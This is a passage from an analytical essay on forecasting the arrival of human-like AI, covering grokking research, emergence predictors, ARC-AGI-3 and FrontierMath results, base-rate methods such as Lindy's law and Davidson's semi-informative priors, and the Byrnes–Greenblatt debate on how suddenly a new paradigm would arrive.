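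Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. When they examined the trained weights, they found that the network turns each number into an angle. To add two numbers, it combines their angles, so the wrapping around happens automatically, as it does with the hand of a clock. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, it computes

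cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113),

which has its largest value, 1, when *c* is correct. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

It needs several values of *k* because one alone barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is too large by 8 still scores 0.998. If the five waves count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the one that is too large by 8 totals only about 1.4.

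Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could go back through saved copies of the network from earlier in training and check how much of it was already in place. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss. Remove everything from the network's output except the five waves, and compute the loss. It falls as the waves become able to solve the problem by themselves.
- Excluded loss. Remove only the five waves, and compute the loss on the training examples. It rises as the network comes to depend on the waves instead of on memorized answers.

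In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized its examples and did not use the waves. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was building the new method while its answers on unseen sums were still bad. The test loss fell suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network discarded what it had memorized. This happened because of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The five waves need smaller weights than a memorized table does, so weight decay favors them.

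This is a difference in kind in the sense that the network now uses a different mechanism. It began like the pupil who has memorized the times table and ended like the one who can work out 7 × 23, after nothing but more training on the same examples. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general principle. But the network is tiny, and grokking is not inevitable. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic.

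The two measures would have given a forecaster thousands of passes' warning, but the forecaster could not have computed them at the time, because the five values of *k* came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the change would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, researchers still typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

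### Warnings before the jump

Snell and colleagues found a way to get some warning without knowing the mechanism. They took models that were still guessing on a test and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them a little further on examples of that test. With fine-tuning, models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of their original training, and the more examples the researchers used, the earlier this happened. They fitted a curve to this relationship,

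*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *D* is the number of examples, *E* is the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. They then followed the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, to predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

The method predicted the rise in scores on all four tests, but not very far ahead. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, it worked from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed for the rise, and on the other two tests, about half. If a developer's computing power quadruples every year, this gives six months to a year of notice. Once scores have started to rise, OpenAI has predicted them from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Fine-tuning also requires a test with sample answers, so it can't predict an ability nobody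 has thought of testing.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a known mechanism to forecast the emergence of simple copying. If a text contains "Neville-Neil" and later "Neville", a model with this ability predicts "-Neil" next. Transformers do this with two components. The first records, for each piece of text, which piece came just before it. The second uses that record to find the earlier "Neville" and copy what followed it. The first component usually forms before the second.

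Howe trained 30 small networks that were identical except for their random starting weights, and raised an alarm in each when the first component reached a set strength. Copying appeared a median of 975 steps later, or about 15% of the training run. An alarm based on the loss ranked the networks equally well, but gave only 50 steps' notice. Across 80 runs with various settings, copying arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded, so an alarm at step 5,000 would mean copying at about step 5,950. Howe set a range around this ratio before doing five new runs, and copying arrived within that range in all five.

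The result is more convincing because Howe also tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where the first component is useful for something else, the method gave false alarms for all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. These false alarms disappeared when the method also required a slight improvement in copying. But Howe points out that nobody knows of such a precursor for most of the abilities that people worry about, and that developers train each of the largest models only once.

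Training only once matters because chance affects when an ability appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and retrained them on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions. One group of copies scored almost nothing because it never learned to answer in the right form, while the other did at least as well as guessing. The groups stayed distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of right answers. All the copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the form.

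On this account, the probability that a training run succeeds grows with the model's size. Suppose it is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A developer who trains one of each has a 64% chance of seeing failure up to some size and success above it, which looks like a threshold. Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold in a separate experiment on long additions. Single-layer networks never learned to handle sums longer than those in training, at any width the researchers tried.

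*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same randomness within training. It compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes on tasks such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs, and some of the smallest models never learned. Each jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier pieces of text affect the next prediction. Copying the new attention patterns into a version of the network saved just before the jump restored most of the missing ability. The earlier network was like the chimpanzee in the reply to Deutsch, which has A, B and C but lacks D.

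To predict a jump with a hidden precursor, a forecaster has to know what the precursor is, how long before the ability it usually appears, and how much that interval varies between training runs. Researchers know all three for copying in small transformers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists predicting such thresholds from small models and internal measurements as an open problem.

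### ARC-AGI

The abilities in these experiments are small. Two recent series of benchmark scores come closer to measuring what people mean by human-like thought. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

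In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version of the ARC-AGI test but 3% on the second, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats anything under 5% as noise. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on the second version, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

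The third version replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published shortly before the games launched in March 2026, said that success would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration and goal acquisition. At launch, people could solve all the games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best AI system at the time scored 0.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), published six months later.

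| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each move. When they let it keep its reasoning and summarize old moves, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale.

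ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, The Decoder reported. That is reasonable for ranking models but can mislead forecasters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the same model that range from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the setup and on how much reasoning the testers allowed. The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. They have a product to promote, but if their figure is right, much of the shortfall in the standard scores in mid-2026 came from a lack of memory that ordinary software could supply.

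Memory can't explain the whole rise, because scores also rose steeply with the standard setup. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change". Before the launch, its staff had expected people to still need fewer actions than even an AI that solved every game. With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, had taken LLMs' weak results on other interactive tests to suggest "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". Six months later, Astra had closed the gap, at least on these games.

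This also bears on learning from little experience, which had seemed the most likely remaining difference in kind. Astra learned the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need. But it kept those rules in notes and in its working record of the game, not in its parameters, so it would have to learn them again the next day. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as AGI.

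### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, consists of unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the first ones appeared in November 2024, Terence Tao expected them to hold out against AI for several years at least. Epoch then added Tier 4, a set of about fifty problems at the level of research. At its launch in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, which is two or three problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

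The scoring exaggerates this rise, because a long calculation with one mistake gets no credit, but it can't explain the whole rise. If every problem took 20 independent steps, a score of 5% would mean an error rate of 14% per step, and a score of 97.6% would mean about 0.1%. The error rate per step would still have fallen more than a hundredfold in 14 months.

The timing was easier to foresee than the first score suggested. Epoch recorded 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. A straight line through 5% in July 2025 and 31% in January gives about 66% for September. But percentages can't keep rising in a straight line, so forecasters often extend the odds instead. The odds of solving a problem rose from 1:19 to about 1:2.2, an 8.5-fold increase in six months. Eight more months at that rate gives odds of nearly 8:1, or 89%. This calculation is made in hindsight from two scores, and Epoch changed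 some of the problems in between, but anyone who made it in January would have been roughly right. It could not have been made in July 2025, when there was only one score.

### Jumps without a known precursor

In March 2026 every model's standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1%, and a forecaster could not have told from those scores whether a jump was a few months or twenty years away. The models presumably improved internally before their scores rose, but nobody has identified a measurement that would have shown it. The same was true of Word in Context in 2020.

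When a model's score on a test is no better than chance, a forecaster can only use how often such scores have later risen. In 2022, Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models scored no better than chance. If models trained with ten times the computing power had then beaten chance on a third of those tasks, one in three would be a fair starting estimate of the probability that scores on any other such test would rise, though it would not show which ones. The estimate also has to count the tests on which scores did not rise, and people seldom write papers about those.

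These benchmark results are weaker evidence against premise 3 than the laboratory experiments. Nanda and colleagues changed only the length of training, and Google's two PaLM models differed mainly in size. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether one change explains most of the difference. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so the cause could be more computing power, many small improvements or a new idea that OpenAI hasn't published.

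## Forecasting an arrival that depends on a new idea

If Hard AI needs a new paradigm, and benchmark scores are little help in predicting when someone will think of it, a forecaster would still know how long people have been looking, how often they have found comparable ideas and roughly how many of them are at work. But calculations from these facts that look reasonable put the chance of a breakthrough within ten years anywhere from under 3% to over 80%. A forecaster would also have to estimate how sudden the arrival would be. The second conclusion is that Hard AI would look sudden, and how sudden depends on how much work lies between the first sign that a new idea works and a finished system.

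### Popper's argument

The philosopher of science Karl Popper, whose account of conjecture and criticism Deutsch builds on, argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that what people know strongly affects what happens, and that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". So nobody can predict events that depend on that growth.

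The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation in which one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, so there is no longer a future invention to predict.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which claim to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict an eclipse. But Deutsch points out that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not even consider them unlikely. If AGI depends on an explanation of creativity that nobody has, any date for AGI is also a prophecy. Some of Deutsch's followers reject probabilities as well as dates. They argue that probabilities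 make sense in poker because the deck is fixed, but nobody knows what new ideas people will have.

The wheel is a poor comparison for AGI, though. Describing a wheel is almost the same as inventing it, but people have described thinking machines for centuries without being able to build one. A prediction can specify what an invention will do without specifying how it will work. Similarly, a burglar who works through a safe's 10,000 possible combinations at 500 a day has a 50% chance of finding the right one within ten days, even though he has no idea which one it is.

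The burglar knows that there are 10,000 combinations, but nobody knows how many ideas researchers will have to try. Popper is still right that a forecaster cannot work out the date from the content of the missing idea. The forecaster has to estimate the odds from something else, such as the history of similar searches.

If the date is unknowable, Popper's argument also rules out the prediction of some skeptics that Hard AI will not arrive this century, just as it rules out the prediction that it will arrive by 2030. Refusing to give any odds at all is also hard. Anyone who would turn down an even bet that Hard AI will arrive by next week already thinks the probability of that is below one half, and we can then ask them about next year and the year after.

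### Waiting for the next transformer

Scott Alexander takes his odds from past advances in AI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. He doesn't write out a formula, but his figures match the usual one. If a wait has lasted *a* years so far, the chance that it will end within the next *t* years is

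*t* / (*t* + *a*).

The formula is based on the assumption that we are at a random moment in the wait, so the fraction that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will end within *t* years only if the *a* years so far are at least *a*/(*a* + *t*) of the total. The chance of that is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*), which equals *t*/(*t* + *a*).

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way about the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The formula gave a 25% chance that the wall would fall within 2.7 years and a 75% chance that it would fall within 24. That left a 50% chance that it would fall between 1972 and 1993, as it did in 1989.

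Alexander chooses *a* by asking which past advance the missing idea would resemble. LeCun thinks AGI may still use deep learning but will not be an LLM, which suggests an idea about as important as the transformer. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which might be a bigger change.

| Last comparable advance | Years since (*a*) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
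|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 13% |

Alexander uses the two middle rows. He argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as big as deep learning should allow a one-in-four chance that it will come by about 2031, roughly when many people who trust LLMs expect AGI anyway. That is a good reply to anyone who assumes AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. But the first and last rows show how much the forecast depends on the choice of *a*. We can't learn from history which row applies, because that depends on the content of an idea nobody has had yet, which is the problem Popper identified.

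The assumption about a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to write about paradigms when AI is in the news, often soon after an advance. A small *a* then makes the formula optimistic. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of an equally important advance by 2026, but by Alexander's reckoning none came. The formula can also be too pessimistic. In 2009, 42 years after the previous landmark on his list, it would have given a 2% chance of another within a year, but Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010.

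Alexander considers two objections. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones should take longer. He replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which in practice keeps the time between new ideas about constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. The other objection is that a new idea takes years to develop, as the transformer did in the five years before ChatGPT. He answers that most of that time went into building up computing power, which the companies now have. For these reasons he treats his figures as an upper limit on the wait.

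A more serious problem is that the formula estimates when the next idea of a certain size will come, but that idea may not be the one Hard AI depends on. For example, the next advance as big as deep learning might make models ten times cheaper without making them more human-like.

### A steady rate of discovery

The same list of landmarks supports another calculation. It contains six advances in about 70 years, or 0.086 a year. If advances come independently at a constant average rate *r*, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

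1 − e^(−*rt*),

which is 58% for ten years. Here, unlike under Lindy's law, the time since the last advance makes no difference. A gambler who has waited an hour for a double six is no closer to one and no further from it.

This estimate depends on which advances we count. If we count only neural networks, deep learning and the transformer, the ten-year chance falls to 35%. If we use only the period since 2010, which had four advances in 16 years, it rises to 92%. The list also omits backpropagation, which Constantin considered one of the few major advances in the field, and this leaves a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. At a constant rate of 0.086 advances a year, the chance of at least one of the five gaps between landmarks being that long is only about 12%, which suggests that the list is missing entries or the rate has changed.

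This method can easily account for the chance that the next idea is the wrong one. If each advance has a one-in-three chance of being the one that Hard AI needs, the rate falls to a third and the ten-year chance falls from 58% to 25%. If each has a one-in-six chance, the ten-year chance is 13%. Nobody knows the right fraction, but leaving it out means assuming that the next advance is certain to be the right one.

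### Seventy years of failed attempts

Tom Davidson reached much lower figures in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive. His definition of AGI also required the software to cost no more than a person doing the same work.

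He began with Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each year is one attempt, the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020 imply a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year, and about 20% for AGI by the end of 2036. Lindy's law with *a* = 64 also gives about 20%.

Davidson rejected this result because the rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The organizers of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field hoped for a significant advance in one summer, but even they were not that optimistic.

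He therefore replaced the initial one half with a smaller number, 1/*N*, chosen from experience with other ambitious projects. With his usual settings, the chance of success in the next *t* years, after *n* years of failure, works out to

*t* / (*t* + *n* + *N* − 1).

This is the Lindy formula with *N* − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. If *N* is 100, it is 8.9%.

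The forecast then depends on *N*. Davidson listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, but he acknowledged that the list leaves out failures. He also used a study of notable mathematical conjectures, in which an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. As a third check, he reasoned that the method should not predict implausibly many world-changing inventions when applied to everything else scientists were trying to build in 2020. He chose a range of 100 to 1,000 for *N*, with 300 as his best guess, and said that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

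The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson could count each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, or in the computing power used for the largest system, instead of each year. Both were growing fast, so each year would contain more attempts. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if he counts research and to 15% if he counts computing power. He combined all three, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the combined estimate reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

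The starting date matters less when each year is weighted by its technological progress. Technology hardly changed in most of the years before 1956, so Davidson's weighting counted that whole period as only 139 modern years. Including it lowered the estimate for *N* = 300 only from 4.2% to 3.1%. If every year counted equally and people were said to have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, nearly 7,000 years of failure would lower the chance by 2036 to 0.2%.

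Davidson lists as a weakness that his method ignores all evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. This is hardly a weakness for someone who accepts premise 4, which rules out progress on current methods as evidence. But the method still gives little reason for complacency, because a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few. Davidson therefore concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

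Repeating Davidson's calculation at the end of 2026, with years counted as attempts, gives a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years for *N* = 300 and 5.6% for *N* = 100. Alexander's row for the transformer gives 53%. Most of the difference comes from what each method counts as a success. Alexander counts the transformer as a success and assumes AGI needs one more idea of that size, while Davidson includes it in 70 years of failed attempts because nobody built AGI. Alexander's method suits someone who thinks researchers have found most of the ideas AGI needs, and Davidson's suits someone who can't estimate how many it needs.

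Both also depend on the future search resembling the past one. The 1-in-170 figure for conjectures applies to human mathematicians, but a single OpenAI model has since solved or made progress on more than 370 problems at once.

### Flight and fission

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that even people close to an invention often misjudge how soon it will arrive. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. In early 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when a colleague asked what that meant, he said ten percent. Less than four years later, Fermi was in charge of the Chicago pile, which produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

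Yudkowsky inferred from past examples that a major technology can seem decades away when it is five years off, even to the people who are about to build it. If so, the absence of obvious signs is poor evidence that AGI is distant. But he chose those examples because the forecasters had overestimated the wait. Forecasters have also underestimated it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

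Fermi's estimate of ten percent was also not clearly a mistake, since events with a 10% probability happen one time in ten. He also had reason to raise it well before 1942. By the spring of 1939, experiments had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron, which made a chain reaction look much more likely. The Wrights' prospects also improved soon after Wilbur's gloomy forecast, which he made after a disappointing season with a glider. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, found that the published figures for lift were unreliable, and measured their own. Their next glider flew well.

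In both cases, one good measurement gave the inventors a year or more of warning, but outsiders had much less. In October 1903, 69 days before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

The airplane and the nuclear reactor differed in how soon they had large effects. The Wrights' first flight covered 120 feet, and airplanes took years to become useful for much. Fermi's pile first ran at half a watt, and less than three years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. In a long written discussion in 2021, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and colleagues argued about which of these AGI would resemble. Christiano, an AI researcher, held that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a great deal of further work. He argued that where the rewards are large, many people are already looking for improvements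 and have usually found the easy ones. On this view, a few people could invent the airplane in a bicycle shop because the first airplane was worth so little.

Rob Bensinger, who took Yudkowsky's side, replied that people's expectations about impact don't change the physics. A bomb that works on a new principle will be as powerful as that principle makes it, regardless of what happened with steam engines and telescopes. He compared using general base rates here to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have any books because most shops don't sell them.

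Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that he would start from the base rate, which he put at perhaps 5% for illustration, and raise it on learning that the bomb used entirely new physics. But he saw no comparable fact about AGI, because he was not convinced that general intelligence is a different sort of thing from what neural networks already do. Premise 2 therefore affects the forecast of abruptness as well as the need for a new idea, because only people who accept it have this reason to distrust base rates from ordinary technologies.

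### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, accepts something close to premise 2 and takes it to an extreme conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs don't have it. His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a small genome and has barely changed since people lived on the African savanna, yet it has enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works. Byrnes notes that someone with a correct and complete theory could write a program that does what the cortex does, and that the existing theories yield only unimpressive toys.

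Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could train the new kind of system to human level, using a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, chips made for AI data centers, can do about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed they would finish the training in 23 days. This is close to Byrnes's guess of a couple of weeks.

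He also thinks that when the method still seems irrelevant to AGI, it will be very little research away from superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He says the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of work across the same gap. He expects the step to take at most two years of calendar time, and possibly none if a single training run passes both points.

Byrnes's explanation is that LLMs acquire human abilities early by imitating human text, so even a half-finished LLM is useful. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It would be worse than existing chatbots for most of its development, so it would attract little attention. By the time it could do valuable work that LLMs can't, its developers would already have removed every obstacle Byrnes can think of, and more training would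 take it past human level.

This would produce the sudden arrival that the second conclusion describes. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes compared LLMs to airplanes and the new paradigm to a rocket. Someone who invents a heat tile has made progress toward a rocket but hasn't improved any airplane. Similarly, a forecaster who watched only LLM scores would miss progress on the new paradigm.

Several steps in this argument are doubtful. Byrnes's claim that the cortex uses a simple algorithm is his own reading of a field in which, as he says, the theories disagree. Even a simple algorithm can take a long time to get right. His estimate of the computing power also rests on guesses about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay.

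His date is less unusual than the rest of his view. He says "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody knows. He points out that deep learning was a backwater in 2012 and that it took only five years to get from the first LLMs to GPT-4, so 2030 is possible. But a problem can also stay unsolved for a long time. His "probably" must rest on more than waiting times, because Lindy's law never gives more than a 38% chance of an arrival between 5 and 25 years from now, whatever value of *a* we choose. It assigns too much probability to very short and very long waits.

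He considers the objection that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize but which might still turn out to be simple.

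Seventeen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved it. The comparison still shows that a prize doesn't guarantee a quick answer, since the problem had been open for 167 years. Byrnes also expected LLMs to help find the new paradigm only in the way that Google and other research tools do. The proof casts some doubt on that, because by Alpöge's account an LLM contributed some of the ideas in it.

Byrnes had already conceded in the interview that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have underestimated what LLMs can now do. He no longer says that they will "plateau", because chess programs also keep improving without becoming minds. He thinks LLMs lack the ability to keep building new concepts on top of new concepts. Millions of people in a sealed world, he argues, would invent language, mathematics and an economy over thousands of years, as they did on Earth. He does not believe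 that millions of LLMs would do anything similar without new training data. Nobody can run that experiment, so a shorter version, with a few months of work on an invented subject, would make a better test.

### Whether weaker versions come first

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argues that even a new paradigm would probably arrive in stages, without insisting that LLMs will scale to superintelligence. Before anyone has the complete method, someone will have a worse version that needs far more computing power. Companies have huge data centers and a strong incentive to try it there, so the method will first become useful at a large scale and a high cost. He expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence.

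Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the early version with LLMs, or to train it partly on human text, which would merge its progress into the existing trends. Byrnes doubts that this would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat Bob's words instead would interfere with her learning. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from one another's behavior, and that developers only need to find some use for human data. Greenblatt's view seems more likely to be right, since developers have usually been willing to mix methods when it improved results. AlphaGo, for example, learned from human games before it played against itself.

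Greenblatt's other evidence is that game programs took years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. He estimates that a program like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from the level of a skilled player, better than about 98% of others, to far beyond the human champion. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.2 standard deviations of skill near the top of the human range. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

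How long that takes depends on where the new method starts. If ten H100s are enough to reach human level, as Byrnes thinks, a company with 100,000 of them can multiply the computing power by 10,000 immediately. That is far more than the climb in Go required, and a good part of what Greenblatt's slower climb would require. If the first version already needs all 100,000 chips, the company has none to spare, and further progress has to wait for better algorithms or new data centers. Much of the disagreement about suddenness is therefore about how efficient the first working version will be. Most new techniques start out inefficient, which supports Greenblatt's view. But his figures for AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, show it rising from about the thousandth-best human to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run.

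Byrnes instead compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. The older programs had improved for decades and played at a good amateur level when AlphaGo used a new method to beat a top professional in 2016. This is a fair example of a broken trend. Greenblatt replies that the comparison also undermines the idea that the world will be unprepared, because if LLMs are like the older Go programs, they will be doing a large share of human work before their successor arrives.

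Another reader pointed out that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. The reader concluded that the brain's algorithm should consist of many separately useful parts, and that engineers should see benefits as they add each one. But engineers don't have to copy the parts in the order they evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get nothing out of it until the last piece is in place.

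### Who will be looking

All these estimates treat the search as something people do. If AI systems join in, the rate of discovery could change a great deal. The constant-rate estimate gives a 25% chance within ten years if a third of advances are of the right kind. If AI doubled the rate of discovery, that chance would rise to 44%, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 94%. These figures assume that ideas come in proportion to effort, which may be wrong because testing ideas takes money and computing power however many researchers there are. In the tests of October 2026, models were still much worse than people at inventing a training method.

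Alexander also thinks that while LLMs keep improving with scale, leading companies have little reason to commit to another approach. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try the alternatives they already have, and then progress to resume where it left off. Trend forecasting would then still work even if premises 1 to 3 were true, because the new paradigm would take over where the old one stopped improving.

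This works only if the right idea is among those that already exist. During much of the 43-year gap in Alexander's list, researchers had plenty of alternatives but no great success with any of them. But they also had far less money and computing power than researchers have today, and an idea that failed on the computers of 1985 might work now, as neural networks did.

Byrnes expects the idea to come from a different group of researchers, those who experiment with small models and publish papers that few people read. He doubts that LLMs will become good enough to find it first, and says that if they did, he would still be more worried about what came afterward. His second point is reasonable for someone who works on safety, but in making it he concedes that gradual progress could help predict the arrival, since forecasters can measure how fast LLMs improve at research.

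## What trend forecasts measure and how forecasts have fared

According to premise 4, progress on current methods is weak evidence about when the idea behind Hard AI will come. Forecasters who disagree usually take a curve that has moved steadily for years and extend it to a date. Each curve measures something definite other than Hard AI, so forecasters always need a further assumption to predict Hard AI from it.

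### Loss

The steadiest trend in AI is the fall in loss as networks and their training data grow. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^(0.34) + 410.7 / *D*^(0.28),

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Their largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times as large takes about 100 times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81.

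These figures are easier to picture as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. A hundredfold increase in computing power reduces it from 6.9 to 6.1.

Formulas like this predict loss well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its computing power. But the formula does not predict what a model with a perplexity of 6.1 can do that a model with 6.9 cannot. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) accepts scaling laws but objects that they measure perplexity, not general intelligence.

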